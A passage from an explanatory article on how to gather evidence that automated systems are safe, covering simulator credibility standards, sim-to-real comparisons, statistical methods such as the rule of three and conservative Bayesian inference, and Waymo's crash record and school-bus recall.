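But a buyer can't tell from a ranking whether the best model is good enough. GPT-5.5 came first on breathing problems and still made major safety errors. General scores also seem less useful for choosing between strong models, which can differ in how readily they act. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on cancer treatment decisions and counted hard failures, in which a model overstepped what was safe or committed itself too early. The hard-failure rate was 20.6% for GPT-5.5, 20.9% for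 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and between 4.2% and 7.7% for the other seven models, some of which have freely available weights.

Cautious models with open weights mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but failed to choose it in 7 to 9% of cases, compared with 3.1% for Gemini. A cancer clinic whose specialists review every suggestion might reasonably prefer Gemini, the bolder model, because a specialist can reject a bad suggestion more easily than notice a missing one. A clinic without a specialist on duty would probably do better with a cautious one.

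## What evidence makes such a model credible

The models that assessors use to predict a system's behaviour are credible only for particular uses. A traffic simulator may be good enough for choosing which situations to stage on a test track but not nearly good enough for deciding to remove the safety driver. An assessor therefore has to show that the evidence justifies relying on the model for a stated decision. CMAC's *Stage 7*, part of a guide for medicines manufacturing, describes credibility as "not absolute but context dependent".

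In the multi-company study *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), practitioners who test automated driving said that a simulator can be adequate for testing how a car plans and steers but unsuitable for testing how it perceives, because shadows, reflections and sensor effects are costly or difficult to reproduce.

### Five separate questions

Before relying on a simulator of the braking car, engineers need evidence on five points:

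- **Is the code right?** The simulator may contain a bug or calculate too coarsely. If it moves the car in steps of a tenth of a second, a car at 50 km/h jumps 1.4 metres at a time, which matters if it stops 2 metres from a pedestrian.
- **Are the inputs right?** Brake figures from a test track with new tyres may not suit a three-year-old car on worn asphalt.
- **Do the outputs match reality?** Engineers compare simulated results with measurements that they did not use to build the simulator.
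- **Does the match hold where the decision will be made?** NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) uses the term "domain of validation" for the range of inputs over which the outputs agree with the comparison data. A simulator will usually run far outside that range. It will produce a stopping distance on packed snow even if nobody has ever compared one with a real stop.
- **How uncertain is the answer?** Some uncertainty comes from real variation between streets, and some from the engineers' lack of knowledge. Only the latter shrinks with more measurements.

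A simulator's outputs can match reality even when its inputs are wrong. Suppose that on a wet street the real brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, after a delay of 0.5 seconds, while the simulator uses 7 instead of 6 and a delay of 0.665 seconds. At 50 km/h the two errors cancel, and both the real and simulated cars stop in 23 metres. At 80 km/h the simulated car stops 2.2 metres too early. Checking the simulator's braking rate and delay would reveal errors that comparing stopping distances at 50 km/h would miss.

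### One braking claim, step by step

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation* (2018), usually called V&V 40, gives a procedure for answering these questions. It covers computer models of medical devices, such as heart valves. Its main idea is that a model needs more evidence the more a decision relies on it and the worse the consequences of a wrong decision would be. This idea isn't specific to medicine, so we can apply it to the braking car, again with invented figures.

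Suppose a carmaker has tested its car on dry roads and now wants to run 20 prototypes in the rain, each with a safety driver. The procedure starts with the question that the model should help to answer. Here, the question is whether a car travelling at 50 km/h on a wet street will stop in time, without the driver's help, in at least 90% of encounters where a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. On a typical wet street the car stops after 23 metres, but it may not stop in time if the street is slicker or the detector is slow.

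Next, the engineers write down the context of use, which is what the model will contribute to the decision. Here, the simulator will run 10,000 wet encounters, and the carmaker will consider the result together with 100 track tests with a dummy.

They then rate the model risk, often described as influence times consequence, though engineers tend to rate each as low, medium or high instead of multiplying numbers. To judge influence, the *Context of Use Table*, a one-page template, suggests asking how the decision might change without the model. The simulator's influence here is medium because the decision also relies on track tests. It would be high without them, and low if the carmaker used the simulator only to choose which situations to stage on the track. ASME's worked example, *VVUQ 40.1* (2026), uses a model in this last way, to identify the worst-case size of a knee implant part for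 fatigue testing.

If the simulator gives a wrong answer, the car may hit someone, although the safety driver can often prevent it. If the carmaker removed the driver, the consequence would be more severe, and the same simulator with the same evidence might no longer be good enough.

The model risk determines the credibility goals, which state how strong the evidence must be on each point. The engineers set them before they see any results:

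| Question | Goal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the code right? | Stopping distance within 1 cm of the value worked out by hand | Runs with constant braking, repeated with smaller time steps |
| Are the inputs right? | Braking figures from the streets in the trial | Brake tests on 30 wet streets, with new and worn tyres |
| Do the outputs match reality? | Simulator and track agree on whether the car stops in at least 95 of 100 tests | The same 100 encounters on the track and in the simulator |
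| Does the match hold where it matters? | Tests cover the light, rain and speeds of the planned routes | Comparison of the test conditions with weather and traffic records |
| How uncertain is the answer? | The whole 95% confidence interval lies above 90% | A calculation that combines both kinds of test |

Finally, the engineers collect the evidence and decide whether the model is good enough for its context of use. If they can't reach a goal, they can gather more evidence or use the model for a less demanding purpose. Slides about the standard on the IMAG wiki, a US government site on biomedical modelling, advise redefining the context of use if the plan is not achievable. That changes the risk, and therefore how much evidence the model needs.

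### NASA, the United Nations and the FDA

NASA's standard, whose current version dates from March 2024, also starts from the intended use and weighs a model's influence against the consequences. It puts more emphasis on keeping records. Engineers must document their assumptions, the model's limits and any known defects for whoever makes the decision. According to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, by the software company Validas, the standard also grades the evidence from level 0 (insufficient) to level 4. A handbook from NASA (2026) extends this to AI models. Engineers should find out where the training data came from, test the model on independent data and check that the training data were not "too clean" to prepare it for noisy inputs. According to the handbook, evaluation may be impossible if the developer keeps the training data secret, as many developers do even when they publish the model.

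In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). A companion set of rules, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises in *ADS* (2026), requires them to combine virtual tests with tests on tracks and real roads. Unlike V&V 40, the UN rules do not let a manufacturer rely on simulation alone, however credible.

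The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows V&V 40 more closely. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers AI models whose results companies submit as evidence about drugs. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes the core of the guidance as a seven-step process, based on model risk, for establishing a model's credibility in a specific context of use. In January 2026 the FDA added a short set of general principles, *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026).

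The engineering software firm ESRD, in *Trustworthiness in Simulation*, objects that a model can comply with the ASME and NASA standards and still have no error figure for the quantity that matters to the decision. This is a fair warning about how people may use the standards, since the carmaker could fill in every row of the table with documents about the simulator and never find out how often it is wrong about stopping. The last goal in the table guards against this because it concerns the simulator's answer.

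### When the same car drives in a simulator and on a track

A simulator gives false confidence if it misses failures that happen in reality, and raises false alarms if it produces failures that don't. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Most of the studies proposed ways to reduce this gap, but only 61 measured more than one aspect of it, such as both the sensor images and the car's behaviour. Making simulated images look more realistic does not by itself show that the simulator gives the right test verdicts.

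In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) make one of the clearest direct comparisons between simulated and real driving. They drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles, and repeated the drives in a simulator that copied the car and the rooms. They tested a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering commands, and a system that detected obstacles by lidar and planned a path around them with conventional software.

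The team also tried two hybrids. In the first, the real car drove the real track but received only simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, it received real sensor data into which software had inserted virtual objects. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane:

| System and track | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
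|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

The real car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the simulated car in 5 of 29, but the two never failed in the same row. In two rows only the real car failed, so the simulator gave false confidence, and in one row only the simulated car failed, which was a false alarm. The results agreed only in rows where neither car failed. Comparing only the totals could wrongly suggest that the simulator was roughly right.

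To find the cause of the lidar system's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the fault lay in perception. It had not shown up in simulation because the simulator supplied ideal sensor data. The simulator's physics was also poor. For example, the simulated car travelled 30% too far in a straight line under the same throttle commands. Using the real car with simulated sensors corrected the physics but helped much less than using real sensor data.

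The experiment is small. Even if the simulator were perfect, chance would produce a split as uneven as four failures against none about once in 13 such comparisons. Matching counts of four out of eight could also come from quite different failure rates. The experiment also used a model car indoors, without rain, traffic or low sun. The results support the modest conclusion that agreement on easy drives is poor evidence of agreement on hard ones.

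Simulators can do much better. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used one that reconstructs recorded drives of full-size cars from their sensor data. It compared 138 real drives through junctions with their reconstructions, measuring how close the car came to other vehicles. The correlation between the real and simulated distances was 0.995, where 1 would be perfect. But reconstructing a drive that has already happened is easier than predicting a new one. The comparison also covered ordinary driving, not failures, and the correlation could be this high even if all the simulated distances were too long.

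### Correcting a simulator with paired tests

If engineers run the same encounters in the simulator and on the track, they can measure the simulator's average error and subtract it. The corrected estimate is the average of many simulated results plus the average difference between real and simulated results in the paired tests:

estimate = (1/k) · Σ G′ⱼ + (1/n) · Σ (Fᵢ − Gᵢ)

Here Fᵢ is the real result of paired test i, Gᵢ is its simulated result, and G′ⱼ are the results of k further simulations.

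In the rain example, suppose the simulated car stops in time in 97% of the 10,000 encounters. In the 100 paired tests, both cars stop in time 93 times and both fail four times. In the other three, only the simulated car stops in time. The real car's success rate in the pairs is therefore 93%, which is 3 percentage points lower than the simulated car's 96%. Subtracting this difference from 97% gives a corrected estimate of 94%.

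The correction removes the simulator's average error, however large it is. Whether the estimate is also precise depends on how well the simulator predicts which tests will fail. Luo and colleagues derive a formula for the case in which the engineers first multiply all simulated results by the best coefficient:

variance = (Var(F) / n) · (1 − k/(k + n) · ρ²)

Var(F)/n is the variance of an estimate from n real tests alone, and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. When the number of further simulations, k, is much larger than n, k/(k + n) is close to 1. A correlation of 0.8 then reduces the variance to about 36% (1 − 0.8²) of its value with real tests alone, so each real test adds as much precision as about 2.8 tests without simulation. If k equals n, the variance falls only to 68%.

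The simple difference, with no coefficient, is a little less efficient. If real and simulated results have equal variance, its variance is 2 · (1 − ρ) times that of the real tests alone, or 40% when the correlation ρ is 0.8. Below a correlation of 0.5, the simple difference has a higher variance than the real tests alone.

For the junctions, Luo and colleagues report that the 138 paired drives were as informative as 807 unpaired ones. With a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and the simulator did not reduce the number of real runs needed. Training a function to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed raised the correlation to 0.62, but used 50 of the 200 pairs.

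Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried the simple difference on a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With one control program, the correlation was 0.72 and simulation replaced about a quarter of the real trials. With another program and four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and simulation replaced over 20% of the trials. When the team left out the most difficult starting position but kept the same arm, program and simulator, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator could distinguish difficult starts from easy ones but could not predict the smaller differences among the easy ones, so its usefulness depended on which of these comparisons was needed.

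The method works only if the paired tests and the further simulations are both random samples of the encounters that the car will meet. If the engineers picked difficult cases on purpose, as in a search for failures, they have to weight the results to correct for that choice. The car must also run the same software throughout, since an update can change the difference between simulator and reality.

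Small samples need particular care. Badithela and colleagues warn that some common ways of calculating the confidence interval can make it too narrow, so that it contains the true value less often than it should. In the rain example, this could mislead the carmaker. The usual formula gives an interval of 94% plus or minus 3.4 points, all of it just above the required 90%. But the correction rests on only three tests, and an exact calculation for three cases in 100 gives a range from 0.6% to 8.5%. The true success rate could then be as low as 88.5%, so the car misses the goal. With 200 pairs in the same proportions, the lower end would rise to 90.6% and the car would pass, whereas 200 real tests alone would give a lower end of 88.5%.

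The formula also concerns only averages. If nobody gets hurt in 100 real tests or in their simulated copies, the correction for serious injuries is zero, however inaccurate the simulator is. Paired tests reduce the distance cars must drive to measure common failures but help little with the rarest ones.

### Simulators that are themselves learned

Some developers now test driving software in a world model, a neural network that generates video of what would happen next if the car took a given action. The network learns the streets and the physics from recorded drives, so nobody has to program them. But this gives the simulator the same weakness as the learned systems it tests.

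Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that developers too often judge world models by how realistic the video looks. A test of driving software depends on how the generated world reacts to the software's own actions. Since the recordings mostly come from human drivers, the world model has to guess what happens next if the software brakes later than any human would, and the result can look convincing and be wrong. The team proposes five levels of evidence:

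| Level | What the developers must show |
|---|---|
| 0 | The video looks realistic and stable |
| 1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos |
| 2 | The reactions are valid within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and the model refuses to judge anything outside them |
| 3 | Engineers can tell whether the world model or the driving software caused a failure |
| 4 | Within the stated conditions, good results in the model predict good results in reality |

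In this scheme, a developer may use a world model's results as evidence of safety only at level 4.

The researchers tested two published world models, Vista and Epona, on 400 clips, each with a command such as turning or stopping. Vista produced the more realistic video by the standard measures, but it carried out the commanded manoeuvre in only 33% of clips, compared with 54% for Epona. Choosing at random among the eight manoeuvres would give 12.5%. Vista's generated car stayed within 1.8 metres of the commanded path, on average, for 1.6 seconds, and Epona's for 3.2 seconds.

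Neither model would be suitable for the rain trial. The braking car takes about 2.8 seconds to stop on a wet street, and Vista would become unreliable before then. Epona stays reliable long enough, but its error of 1.8 metres would use up most of the 2-metre margin. Both models were also poor at starting and stopping, and a braking test depends on stopping. Oefinger and colleagues point out that two models are too few to show how often realism and responsiveness diverge. They also compared the generated paths with the commands rather than with real driving, so neither model has fully reached level 2.

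Evidence from levels 1 to 3 helps engineers judge whether a correction based on paired tests still applies when the driving software changes. For a single version of the software, this evidence may be unnecessary, because paired tests can correct any simulator, learned or not, without knowledge of how it works. But developers also want to use the simulator for the next version, which may brake later or swerve more, and the old pairs don't show how the world model responds to those changes.

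### Sensitivity, predictions and expert guesses

Engineers rarely have time to check every input equally well. Sensitivity analysis helps them decide which inputs to check most carefully by changing the inputs and observing how much the result changes. The car in the rain stops after 23.0 metres, 2.0 metres short of the pedestrian. Braking that is 10% weaker adds 1.8 metres, a delay that is 10% longer adds 0.7 metres, and a speed that is 10% higher adds 4.1 metres. Speed has the largest effect, but the car measures it accurately. The braking force on wet streets deserves more attention because it could easily be more than 10% off.

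Changing one input at a time can miss dangerous combinations. The car still stops in time with either 10% weaker braking or a 10% longer delay, but with both it needs 25.5 metres and hits the pedestrian. NASA also allows for a "model uncertainty factor", an adjustment based on experience when data are lacking. If the engineers add 10% to the stopping distance for everything they may have overlooked, the distance becomes 25.3 metres and the claim fails for a typical street.

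A model that engineers have adjusted until it reproduces past tests will naturally reproduce them. More convincing evidence comes from predictions about tests that have not happened yet, which the engineers write down together with the result that would count against the model. The best predictions are those on which rival models disagree. In the example of the two towns, a test in the first town could not expose the network that left out the blurring of outlines in fog. In the foggier town, that network predicts that the car will miss 4.8% of pedestrians, against 6.3% with blurring included, and a count over about 2,000 encounters would usually settle the matter. (Borth and colleagues have not published such a comparison for TNO's network.)

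Some probabilities come from experts because nobody has measured them, but engineers can test the experts too. They might ask an expert to give ranges for 20 quantities, each with a 90% chance of containing the true value, and then measure the quantities. About 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. If only 11 do, the expert is overconfident, and the engineers should widen that expert's other ranges. It also helps to question experts before they hear each other's answers.

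A rough guess may be enough, depending on the miss rate the operator can accept. In the foggier town, the expert's uncertainty about contrast left the miss rate between 4.1% and 5.5%. That range is narrow enough for an operator who can accept 6%, but if the limit is 5%, the operator has to measure the contrast.

Independent reviewers can find errors that the developers do not want to find, and they may ask a different question, as the outside testers of Epic's sepsis model did. NASA's standard nevertheless does not require technical reviews, only a record of the results if they take place. A review is most useful if the reviewers can run the model with their own inputs and choose some of the tests. Reviewers who only read the documents can notice that a test is missing, but they are unlikely to notice that the simulator's wet streets are less wet than real ones.

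### Where the chain of evidence ends

A sceptic may object that each piece of evidence needs further evidence, without end. The simulator needs evidence from track tests, which are only good evidence if the dummy looks like a person to the car's camera. Judging that takes a model of what the detector responds to, and that model needs evidence too. NASA even allows engineers to compare a model with a more detailed model instead of the real system. Oefinger and colleagues used a neural network to work out which path each generated video showed, so they first had to test that network on real clips, where its average error was 0.77 metres.

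The usual reply is that the evidence only has to be good enough for the decision, so engineers can stop once the remaining error is too small to change what they would do. In the model car experiment, the researchers checked the cameras that tracked the car by using them to measure the distance between two markers known to be 240 millimetres apart. The average error was 0.4 millimetres. The differences between the real and simulated paths ranged from about 30 centimetres to nearly 4 metres, so the cameras were accurate enough to show that the paths differed.

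The carmaker can also make the decision easier to support by limiting the prototypes to 30 km/h in the rain. At that speed, they stop after about 10 metres on a typical wet street, and they would stop after 16 metres even if the brakes were only half as effective as the simulator assumes. The engineers then don't need a precise figure for braking on wet streets, though they still need evidence that the detector will notice the pedestrian.

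This reply is right for many decisions, but it assumes that engineers can tell how large the remaining error is, and they often calculate that error with the same model. The operator who could accept a miss rate of 6% stopped measuring because every plausible guess about contrast gave 5.5% or less. If fog also blurs outlines, the true rate is 6.3%, and a sensitivity analysis of a network that omits blurring would not reveal this. Comparing the network with a second model does not help if both teams left out the same effect.

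The reply also fails when someone reuses old evidence for a new decision. The carmaker collected its evidence for 20 cars with safety drivers. Two years later, somebody may cite the rain simulator's earlier validation to support running a thousand cars without drivers. A success rate of 94% was acceptable when a person could step in, but would be far too low without one. To prevent this, NASA has engineers record a model's permissible uses and compare every proposed use with them.

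For very rare and severe failures, sufficient evidence may not exist. If the limit is one fatal failure in 100 million hours, 200 paired tests are far too few, and the engineers can only extrapolate from common failures to rare ones. That leaves the sceptic's question, whether the extrapolation is valid, unanswered. The carmaker can still go ahead, for instance because human drivers kill people too, but it can't claim to have shown with the model that the risk is acceptable.

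## How much real operation can show, and for how long

A carmaker that can't calculate the risk of a fatal crash can instead put its cars on the road and count the crashes. It doesn't need a model of the environment, because the cars encounter snow, parked vans and carnival parades as often as they occur on those roads. But rare harms take a very long time to count, and the result describes only the software the cars ran and the places and period in which they drove.

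### Miles without a death

Suppose a car has a fatal crash with probability p in each mile, independently of every other mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If p were high, a long run without a death would be surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance, so they look for the value of p at which e^(−pn) equals 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives

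p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which also gave the limit for simulations without a failure. An assessor can rule out any failure rate above 3/n with 95% confidence, because a rate that high would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than the rate on American roads, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

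A single death during those years would raise the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the fleet would need to drive 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are far more common, with 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 4 million miles without one would be enough to show a rate no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot show that a car is safe enough before it goes on sale, at least in terms of deaths and injuries.

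### Making use of earlier evidence

The rule of three does not use what engineers know about how the car works. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW avoided the "Approval Trap" of relying on field tests alone when it sought approval for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, a car has three different sensors and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. If they fail independently, these counts imply that the car as a whole misses about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. Testing only the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

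The hundredfold saving, like the benefit of a guard, depends on failures being independent. If spray blinded all three sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, the true miss rate would be about ten times the estimate, and 1,000 encounters would probably include no such case.

Bayesian inference offers a more general way to combine earlier evidence with road miles. The assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate and updates them as the miles accumulate. But hardly anyone can justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and when the cars have few or no failures, the result depends heavily on those starting probabilities. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires only two statements from the assessor. The first is that, with probability θ, the failure rate is at most ε, the developers' target. The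 second is a floor below which the rate cannot fall, since a tyre can burst on any car.

Many sets of starting probabilities fit these statements. Conservative Bayesian inference finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. After n miles without a failure, it gives a probability of at least

θ · e^(−εn) / [θ · e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) · e^(−pn)]

that the true rate is no higher than p. Let p be the human fatality rate and ε a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the target needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Starting from 50%, the assessor needs 273 million miles, and from 10%, 476 million.

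For the first of these assessors, a death raises the required distance from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, assuming a floor of one death in 10¹⁵ miles, a value that Zhao and colleagues use as an example. The assessor's 90% could mean that the car is almost perfect. An almost perfect car would practically never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car belongs to the other 10%.

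Justifying θ, the assessor's confidence in the system before road testing, takes most of the effort. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no road miles, so a developer has an incentive to set θ high. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults. Few such records exist for large neural networks. A high θ is easier to justify for a simple guard that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

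The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that the miles are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to tests that may be correlated. The records must also be detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. If the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, an assessor who is trying to be cautious may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

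### Waymo's record

Ten years after the RAND report, Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has driven almost exactly the distance the report called for. By June 2026 its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's published safety figures. About 92 million of these were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

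The comparison group is human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, on roads other than freeways. Waymo takes their crashes from police reports and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also adjusts the injury figures upwards because police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. Researchers from the company have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently with data from 56.7 million miles. The latest figures include every crash in which a Waymo was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault:

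| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. If we treat the human figures as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in injury crashes runs from 79% to 85%. The interval for serious crashes is wider, from 85% to 99%, because Waymo had only three such crashes.

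These intervals do not cover doubts about the comparison itself. The adjustment for unreported crashes is a national estimate that may not suit these cities, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The figures are not adjusted for time of day, and the cities get hardly any snow. The human average also includes drunk and tired drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo replies that the average is the right comparison for measuring its effect on today's traffic.

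The size of the reduction also depends on the city. Waymo's injury rate is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but its reduction relative to human drivers is larger, at 90% compared with 71%, because human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. The researchers had to judge from each description whether a person would have reported the crash. They could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors,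 which do not publish their mileage.

The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is therefore strong, but the evidence about deaths is much weaker, because at the national rate we would expect only about three in 271 million miles. The rule of three also assumes that the car doesn't change, but many versions of the software drove those miles.

### The stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

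Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it. No sensor had failed, and getting out of a bus's way is sensible in most traffic.

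Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. The company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. By then it knew of 12 police citations over about seven weeks. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles per week, so the police issued roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. None of these incidents led to a collision, so none appears in the table above. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall, its safety chief also said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, which can be true despite the citations.

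The correction did not end the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigators, describes how an empty Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Testing the driving software alone could not have revealed this failure, because a person gave the wrong answer.

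Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November NHTSA began to investigate whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Austin's schools had recorded 19 violations. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's response that it has had no school-bus citation since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and police do not cite every violation. It would be more informative to know how many stopped school buses the cars have encountered since March than how many months have passed.

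The average can obscure other scenarios in the same way. In May 2026 Waymo filed another recall because, on faster roads, its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In January of that year, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car (Education Week, 2026). Waymo said its system had detected her as soon as she began to emerge. This closely resembles the case of the braking car and the pedestrian behind the van, where a better detector would not have helped.

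### Losing fitness without breaking

The August release made Waymo's cars less fit although every part still worked. Fitness can also decline when nobody touches the software, and each kind of change calls for its own monitoring:

| Change | Example | What the operator can monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The environment drifts | Electric scooters become common | How often each kind of encounter occurs, compared with the operational profile in the assessment |
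| People adapt | Pedestrians learn that the car always stops and step out later | How close other people come to the car, and their complaints |
| Parts wear | Scratches build up on a lens | Disagreement between sensors, and detection rates in similar weather |
| The software changes | An update alters how the car predicts buses | Incidents with the old and new versions on the same streets in the same weeks |

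Adaptation by the people around a system is the hardest of these to monitor because it can make the system look better than it is. Education Week reports that Atlanta's school district urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a stop. If the drivers hold children back until the car has gone, fewer children will be in danger, and the incident count will fall even if the software is no better. A hospital has the same problem when nurses learn to double-check an unreliable program. The hospital may not notice how much it depends on the nurses' checks until new staff arrive.

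For each quantity, the operator needs a threshold at which to investigate. Suppose a fleet normally has 20 sudden stops a week. Chance alone will produce 31 or more about once in 74 weeks. If a fault raises the average to 30, an alarm set at 31 will usually go off within two or three weeks. An alarm set at 35 will give a false warning about once in 13 years but will take about five weeks on average to detect the same fault. The choice depends on what an investigation costs and how much harm the fault could do in the extra weeks.

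This approach works for frequent events. A fleet that expects one serious crash a year can't wait for a significant increase in crashes, so operators watch more common events, such as sudden stops or human drivers having to take over. But fewer take-overs do not necessarily mean fewer crashes. Zhao and colleagues argue that the trend in take-overs is useful for planning but not for safety claims.

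### Monitoring without the right answers

Many failures, like missed pedestrians, leave no trace in the system's own records. If the car in Austin had relied on the assistant's answer, it would have recorded a bus without active signals. Cameras on the bus showed that the answer was wrong.

A successful intervention can also remove the evidence needed to judge it. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a car brakes and nothing happens, the braking was not necessarily needed. Engineers then have to work out from the recorded data what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on how they model other road users' reactions. Similarly, if doctors treat a patient after a sepsis alert and the patient never develops sepsis, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the alert was false or the treatment worked.

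One remedy is to have people review a random sample of ordinary recordings, including those in which the system reported nothing unusual. If they check 3,000 encounters and find no missed pedestrian, the rule of three puts the miss rate below one in 1,000. Sampling is practical for common errors but not for rare ones, and it works only if reviewers can see what the system missed. Outside sources, such as bus cameras, other road users and hospital laboratories, are valuable because they do not share the system's blind spots.

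### What survives an update

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same software version the claim is about. This is the safest rule, but it leaves very little evidence about a system that changes often. A fleet that drives two million miles per week covers about 8.7 million miles in a month. If it uses one version for that month and nobody dies, the rule of three shows only that the version's fatality rate is below 34 per 100 million miles, about 30 times the human rate.

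Counting all the old miles as if nothing had changed would be too generous, as the August release showed. A compromise is to argue that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. If the old version met its limit with probability c, and the new one is at least as safe with probability φ, then the new version meets the limit with probability of at least

c + φ − 1

With both at 95%, an update lowers the assessor's confidence to 90%. Ten such updates with no new evidence would lower it to 45%. Driving more miles can restore it. Zhao and colleagues have extended conservative Bayesian inference to combine the two kinds of evidence, and they use the same approach for a car that moves to a new city.

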